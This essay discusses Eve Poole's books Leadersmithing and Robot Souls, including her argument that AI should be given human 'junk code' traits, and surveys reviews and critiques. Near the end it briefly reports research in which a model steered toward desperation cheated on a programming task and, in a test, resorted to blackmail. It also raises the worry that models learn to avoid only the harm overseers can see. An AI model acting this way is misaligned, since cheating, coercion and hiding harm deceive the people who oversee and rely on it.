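Bloomsbury published *Leadersmithing* in 2017. Poole wanted a gentler way to use the research, since people avoid adversity if they can and most will never go on an expensive course, and she found it in apprenticeship. In her Church Times article *Learn to lead as you work, but start small*, she described a miniature marble font she had been given, a copy of one from a church in Cadgwith, Cornwall. Apprentices who had spent seven years learning to carve the local serpentine stone would copy the font in miniature to prove they were ready for full-sized work. Poole thought leaders could practise the same way, by doing small things well until they were ready for bigger ones.

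The first half of the book covers the theory, with a chapter on character, and the second half has 52 exercises, one for each week of the year. Poole arranged them like a pack of cards:

- Diamonds are about sharpness, or knowing and managing yourself. In one, readers draw the ideal colleague who would make up for their weaknesses, perhaps with big ears for listening or octopus tentacles for multitasking.
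- Clubs are about physical impact and health. The queen asks readers to look through their diary for things that will drain their energy, and to schedule something restorative, such as sleep, music or bananas.
- Spades are practical tools for getting things done through other people, including delegation and networking.
- Hearts are about putting people at ease. Poole drew here on her time at Lucie Clayton College in Kensington, where she learned to walk with a book on her head and concluded that manners are a way of making others comfortable.

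Readers score themselves on each card. An appendix shows which "hand" of cards suits each of the 17 critical incidents, so someone who dreads a board meeting can look up what to practise.

The Ace of Spades is about difficult conversations, which Poole considers arguably the most important skill a leader has. It offers two scripts, recommended by Sarah Cartwright, an expert on personal impact. Poole set them out in a series for HR magazine. The script for refusing a request has five steps:

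1. Say the person's name.
2. Acknowledge what they have asked for.
3. Say that you are going to say no.
4. Give only one reason.
5. Offer an alternative if you can.

In her example, Jo wants the leader to stay late and finish a report. The leader repeats the request, refuses, mentions a dinner appointment, and offers to brief Sam instead and check the report first thing in the morning. The fourth step is probably the most useful. People who feel guilty about refusing tend to keep adding reasons, which gives the other person more to argue with.

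The second script is for asking a big favour, in this case asking Sam to stay late. The leader admits that the request is enormous, gives one reason and promises Sam a favour in return. Read together, the examples could suggest that leaders should get to dinner by having someone else work late, though Poole perhaps did not intend this.

She admits that the scripts feel clunky until they become a habit, and tells readers to start practising. They can choose how much pressure to add. A nervous manager could begin by refusing something trivial, then rehearse with a colleague who has agreed to argue back. This practice costs almost nothing and comes closer to real muscle memory than the simulation does, because the manager can repeat it as often as necessary.

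*Leadersmithing* was one of six books shortlisted in the "Leading the Team" category at the first Business Book Awards (2018), which received 150 entries and shortlisted 36 authors. Campbell Macpherson's *The Change Catalyst* won both the category and the overall prize. *Leadersmithing* was Highly Commended, according to the Greenbelt festival's profile of Poole, which also mentions her popular TEDx talk on the book. The publisher's promotional quotes include praise from the actor Joanna Lumley, the chief executive of Unilever and the commandant of Sandhurst.

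Students on George Fox University's doctorate in leadership have written more candidly about the book. Michael Hansen, a former army officer, liked that it is for leaders at every level (*We CAN change the cards we are dealt AND how we play*, 2025). In *The Leader and Her Beautiful Brain* (2023), Todd Henley enjoyed it too, but felt "rather overwhelmed" by 52 things to master. He also wished Poole had said more about what stress does to the body. In reply, his fellow student Jenny Dooley worried about accomplished people with a history of trauma, who never get a break from these feelings. Poole did warn in her 2014 column that staying under such pressure for long is unhealthy. Ashridge also told business schools to make these courses voluntary and to use experienced staff, but someone working through the cards alone has no tutor to notice when the pressure has become too much.

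## What does Robot Souls argue, and does the argument hold?

Poole had the idea for *Robot Souls* on the beach at North Berwick, east of Edinburgh, while her children were digging in the sand. Children had played there for thousands of years, and she wondered whether any would be there in another thousand. She explains in *What is distinctive about being human?*, an undated interview on the podcast The Examined Life, that AI seemed to her the first tool people had designed to replace themselves. She wanted to know whether people had any right to carry on if AI could do everything better than they could.

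She outlined her answer in a Church Times article, *Will the robots of the future be kind or cruel?* (2022), and Routledge published the book the following August. The first half of the book covers AI, consciousness and how people know things. Poole then turns to the soul and to the traits she calls junk code, and asks how people could cultivate these traits in themselves and program them into machines. She told The Examined Life that she had planned only "a hymn to human creation" and surprised herself by proposing to give the traits to AI.

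### The argument in five steps

1. Designers copied the parts of human intelligence they admired, starting with maths and chess.
2. They left out emotion, error, storytelling and several other traits because they saw them as flaws.
3. In people these traits are safeguards. They hold communities together and encourage reciprocal altruism, which means helping others who may help in return later. They have kept a species with free will alive.
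4. Engineers are now giving machines something like free will without the safeguards. Poole's example is a Mars rover that can reprogram itself after a meteor hits it.
5. Programmers should therefore give AI the junk code too.

The fourth step explains her urgency. A calculator without a conscience does no harm because it can only calculate, but a machine that can rewrite its own program may not have a reliable off switch.

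Poole presents the third step as a design problem. She imagines God in a laboratory, with the angels advising against free will because the species will only crash and burn. For the species to survive free will, the designer has to add safeguards. In her Church Times article *AI* (2023), Poole groups these into three pairs: emotions and intuition, uncertainty and mistakes, and storytelling and meaning. Together with free will, they make seven kinds of junk code.

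| Trait | What Poole thinks it does for people |
|---|---|
| Free will | Gives them agency and purpose, but makes the other six necessary |
| Emotions | Make parents bond with helpless infants, and draw people into communities |
| Intuition, or "sixth sense" | Helps them decide when they lack data |
| Uncertainty | Makes them pause and ask someone wiser |
| Mistakes | Teach them what hurts others, and so develop a conscience |
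| Storytelling | Passes a community's values down the generations |
| Meaning-making | Gives them a reason to keep going in hard times |

Poole's treatment of mistakes shows how the steps of her argument fit together. Engineers want machines to be predictable, and Poole says people would sack one that kept getting things wrong, so designers try to remove error. But mistakes help people develop a conscience. A child who hits another child sees them cry, and finds that the adults are cross and nobody wants to play. The child feels ashamed and, after this happens enough times, develops a conscience. A machine that chooses its own actions but has never felt bad about one lacks this restraint. By Poole's reasoning, programmers should let AI make mistakes and learn from how others react.

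She thinks the argument also works for readers who believe in evolution but not in God, since evolution too would have kept the traits that help people survive. This is a bit hasty, because people also inherit traits that were once useful and now do harm, such as a craving for sugar. The argument is strong for emotion, because infants die if nobody cares for them. It is weaker for mistakes, because the benefit comes from learning from them, and people would often be better off making fewer.

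### Junk code and soul

Junk code is code that a programmer could delete without changing what the program does, because it either never runs or has no effect. Poole uses the term ironically, since she thinks people have wrongly dismissed these traits as redundant. George Fox University's *How to Code the Human Soul?*, a doctoral student's post, quotes her suggestion in the book that "Perhaps Junk code is actually soul".

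Usually, though, she treats the traits as signs of a soul rather than the soul itself. In the book excerpt that accompanied her 2023 article, Poole compares the soul to source code, the version of a program that people write and can read. The computer runs executable code instead, and someone who has only that version must guess at the logic behind it. She thinks scientists who explain consciousness are in this position. "I see behind consciousness a design that I would call the soul", she writes. She leaves readers to decide whether evolution or God produced the design.

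Poole illustrates the danger of guessing with an episode of *Doctor Who*. Microscopic healing machines find an injured boy wearing a gas mask, treat the mask as part of his body, and start giving everyone else in London a gas mask for a face. She worries that AI designers are making the same kind of mistake by copying human abilities they don't understand.

The story also counts against her proposal. Programmers who added emotion or storytelling to a machine would still be copying what they can see, without the source code. Poole admitted to The Examined Life that there must be much more to human design than her seven traits, and that adding them "could make that even worse". She still thought adding the traits was the more hopeful choice, because they have served people well.

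### What she would have programmers do

In the book's ninth chapter, Poole considers how to program each trait in turn, and she ends the chapter with a "Robot Manifesto". Another George Fox student reports that Poole would add the higher degrees of free will last, once a robot has shown it can choose safely. But she concedes in the book that "it is not currently possible to code for soul or for consciousness", since nobody agrees on what they are or whether anyone could code them.

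Denyse O'Leary had made much the same objection before the book came out, in *All We Need To Do To Give a Robot a Soul Is…* (2023), a response to the publisher's announcement. It appeared in Mind Matters, a publication of the Discovery Institute, an American think tank best known for promoting intelligent design. She wrote that programmers leave souls out because they "have no idea how to insert them", not because they find them useless. She also pointed out that the soul is traditionally the rational and moral part of a person, whereas Poole's list is of things that look irrational.

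O'Leary is right that Poole doesn't explain how to make a soul. The objection is weaker against the individual traits, because engineers can work on how a machine handles doubt or learns from an error without settling what a soul is. Poole's case would be stronger if she asked for these abilities one by one and kept the word "soul" out of the instructions to programmers.

Some of her proposals are for governments and need no new science. She wants an immediate ban on autonomous weapons, licensing rules that require a human to make any final decision to kill a person, and agreed criteria for when an AI should count as a legal person. O'Leary doubted that Russia, China or North Korea would take any notice, a problem that most arms treaties face.

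For the longer term, Poole takes parenting as her model. Parents give toddlers flat rules, such as not to thump their brother, and teach older children about consequences, such as no pudding if they don't eat their peas. Once children go to school, their parents can't foresee every situation, so they try to give them good values instead. Philosophers call this character-based approach virtue ethics, and Poole thinks AI developers will have to adopt it too, since nobody can write a rule for everything a cleverer being might do. The psychotherapist Mark Vernon, who discussed the book with her in *Loving AIs*, also thought virtue ethics might do better than the "purely utilitarian calculus" behind present systems.

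Utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest good for the greatest number, is Poole's main example of what goes wrong when designers choose an ethic that feels neutral. She cites the idea of letting Covid-19 spread until Britain reached herd immunity, which ministers denied was ever their policy. She thinks it made complete sense in utilitarian terms but horrified people because it meant sacrificing the old and disabled. This is a little unfair to utilitarians, who count an old person's suffering as much as anyone else's and could easily have opposed the idea. Her criticism applies better to a narrow calculation of what each patient costs the state.

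### Did designers leave the traits out?

The second step fits a chess program much better than it fits a chatbot. Language models learn from huge amounts of human writing, which is full of feeling, doubt and stories, and nobody removes the irrational parts. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported patterns of activity inside one model that corresponded to emotions such as fear and desperation and affected its behaviour. These patterns are hard to reconcile with the idea that designers kept emotion out, though they don't show that the model felt anything.

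Developers also try to shape character on purpose. Anthropic's "constitution" for Claude, released in January 2026, describes the values and temperament the company wants the model to have. In it, the company says it generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, which is close to what Poole recommends for parents of older children.

Poole had already conceded part of the point when she told The Examined Life that AI developers had discovered the value of uncertainty. For example, a system that checks scans for cancer can pass a scan to a person when the outputs of its artificial neurons are too evenly split. She also accepted that a lot of AI learns by trial and error.

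Poole's 2022 article gives the example of a simple four-legged robot that the engineer Hod Lipson was working on at Columbia University in 2017. Within a few days, it taught itself to walk across a room. When Lipson's team examined its neural network, they found that it had also learned to read their facial expressions, which it used to judge how well it was doing. So a machine had learned from people's reactions to its mistakes, which is how Poole thinks a conscience begins, although it presumably used the faces only to walk better.

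Her best reply is that a machine can have information about a trait without having the trait. She borrows the French distinction between *savoir*, knowing a fact, and *connaître*, knowing something by acquaintance. AI could *savoir* red, she says, but a person's familiarity with red "comes from somewhere else". She also doubts that an AI could tell a story that makes a listener's heart stop. She has kept to this view. In his summary of their November 2025 interview, Danaylov says she suggested that a simple walking robot might reveal more about consciousness than a huge language model, because consciousness may depend on having a body and needing things.

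That suggests a better version of the second step. Designers have copied much of how people express their junk code, but not the circumstances that made it useful. One of these is childhood, which Poole herself points out robots don't have. A child depends on other people for years and suffers if they turn away.

### Would the traits make a machine safer?

Reciprocal altruism works because people need each other. Suppose a favour takes one unit of effort and a favour in return would save the helper three. The helper then gains on average if the chance of a return favour is more than one in three. Poole had used similar reasoning about firms in *Capitalism's Toxic Assumptions*. But if an AI wants nothing that people can offer, a return favour is worth nothing to it, so it never gains by helping. Poole is most frightened of an AI far cleverer than its makers, which is also the kind most likely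 to want nothing from them.

Poole could answer that emotions make people kind even when they gain nothing by it. Diners tip in restaurants they will never visit again, and a machine with similar feelings might be generous for similar reasons. But emotions also drive jealousy and revenge, and love of family or country has often made people crueller to outsiders. Storytelling is no more reliable, since stories can spread hatred as easily as wisdom.

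Anthropic's researchers found a small example of this in their model. When they artificially strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model became more likely to cheat on a programming task and, in a test scenario, to blackmail. It seems to matter a great deal which emotions an AI has and what triggers them.

Poole writes that junk code is why humans "do not generally career out of control as a species". It can only be part of the reason, because most people also live among others who are about as strong as they are, and under laws that apply to everyone. Tyrants had junk code too, and it did not restrain them once nobody could stop them. A very powerful AI would be in a position more like a tyrant's than an ordinary citizen's.

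Poole called her proposal "outrageous" and "fraught with danger" in the same podcast, but gave several reasons for making it anyway. One is that a single, uniform superintelligence would be vulnerable to a single virus, while living species spread their risk by varying. This is a good reason to build many different systems, but copies of one emotional AI would all share the same weakness. She also thinks it is too late to stop people making machines in their own image, so they should at least do it properly. This argument is more persuasive, though it supports her particular list only if the list makes AI safer.

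### Would acting as if it had a conscience be enough?

In *What to Do About a Problem Like AI* (2023), a Discover magazine article about the forthcoming book, Matt Hrodey asked how to make machines behave ethically "even when we're not watching". This is a good test of a conscience, and it doesn't involve feelings. If a machine reliably refuses to hurt people, even when it is unobserved and the situation is new, guilt would not make them any safer.

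It is hard to know whether the restraint is reliable. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of their answers, which is roughly how a child learns from cross adults. A model trained this way may learn to avoid all harm or only harm that the judges can see. Children can also learn either lesson, and Poole's account of mistakes doesn't explain why most of them learn the first, unless they already care about the child who is crying. If they do, mistakes produce a conscience only in someone who already has the right emotions, and a programmer who added Poole's traits separately could give a model shame without sympathy.

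Her argument about safety therefore does not depend on consciousness, and she seems to agree. She told The Examined Life that the point at which AI gets free will is "probably more relevant" than the point at which it becomes conscious.

Consciousness matters more to her other concern, how people should treat machines. She asks what a conscious AI would feel about makers who had given it no meaning or purpose. In the book she follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in holding that an AI that was both sentient and sapient, roughly able to feel and to reason, would merit full moral status. On the Christian discussion show Premier Unbelievable?, she and Beth Singler, who studies the religious and social side of AI, discussed whether robots with junk code should have rights. When Poole asked a group at New College, Edinburgh, whether they would baptise a robot, they looked "puzzled and quite cross",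 so she asked whether they would baptise an alien.

### Reviews

Robin Gill (2023), an emeritus professor of applied ethics, reviewed *Robot Souls* for the Church Times and called it "a dazzling performance". He thought it well worth buying, though he expected experts to dispute some details. He was less convinced by the proposal to program souls, which he called the "more whimsical solution". Following the theologian Ian Barbour, he preferred the view that technology can do good or harm and that people have to use it virtuously. This is sensible advice about tools, but Poole fears that AI will stop being a tool, and its users' virtue would then offer less protection.

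Chris Preston, a workplace-culture consultant, reviewed *Robot Souls* for managers in an undated piece in theHRDIRECTOR. He called it "a beautiful book", closer to an essay than a business manual. He liked Poole's use of science fiction and didn't miss the usual list of five points to implement. He noted that seven traits make a very slimmed-down picture of humanity, but answered that she only had to pick out what AI needs. Peter Sedgwick (2024) reviewed the book for the journal *Theology*, where he had reviewed *Buying God* favourably four years earlier.

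The publisher's endorsements are also warm, as endorsements usually are. In one, David Gunkel, an American philosopher known for his work on robot rights, calls the idea that robots need souls "provocative—even heretical".

### Interviews and talks

Poole has extended the argument to the people who design AI. She thinks AI resembles its "average creator", whom she describes as rational, introverted and individualistic. In her interview with Taylor & Francis, she called gender bias in AI "a huge risk" and complained that women in the field are "either invisible or airbrushed out of panels". She wanted women on every panel and every senior team, and advised young women considering a career in AI to "hold your nose and dive in". Women on these teams would probably notice faults that men had missed, but their presence alone would not remove the bias, because a model trained on biased writing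 can learn it whoever is in charge.

She also worries about education. Teenagers can get AI to write their essays, but she told The Examined Life that people "only learn by struggling". They will face the same problem at work. Trainees in professional firms used to carry bags and sit through tedious meetings, and in doing so learned how experienced people handled power and awkward clients. If AI does the junior work, firms will need another way to train their future partners.

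At a conference, Poole told deputy heads that sending children to a school specialising in science and technology was a short-term strategy, since AI was already good at those subjects. She said she would choose a school that concentrates on character, such as Gordonstoun. Her recommendation follows from her view that people should cultivate junk code in themselves, though she was not neutral, having chaired Gordonstoun's governors for six years.

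Many of her audiences have been Christian. She discussed the soul with Nick Spencer of Theos in the Reading Our Times episode *When will AI evolve a soul?*, and with the biblical scholar Paula Gooder in a film for St Paul's Cathedral. She also spoke about the book at the Greenbelt festival. In a lecture at Oundle School, Poole asked whether people must learn to be responsible for the souls they are creating. Her 2025 fellowship of the International Society for Science and Religion also recognised this work.
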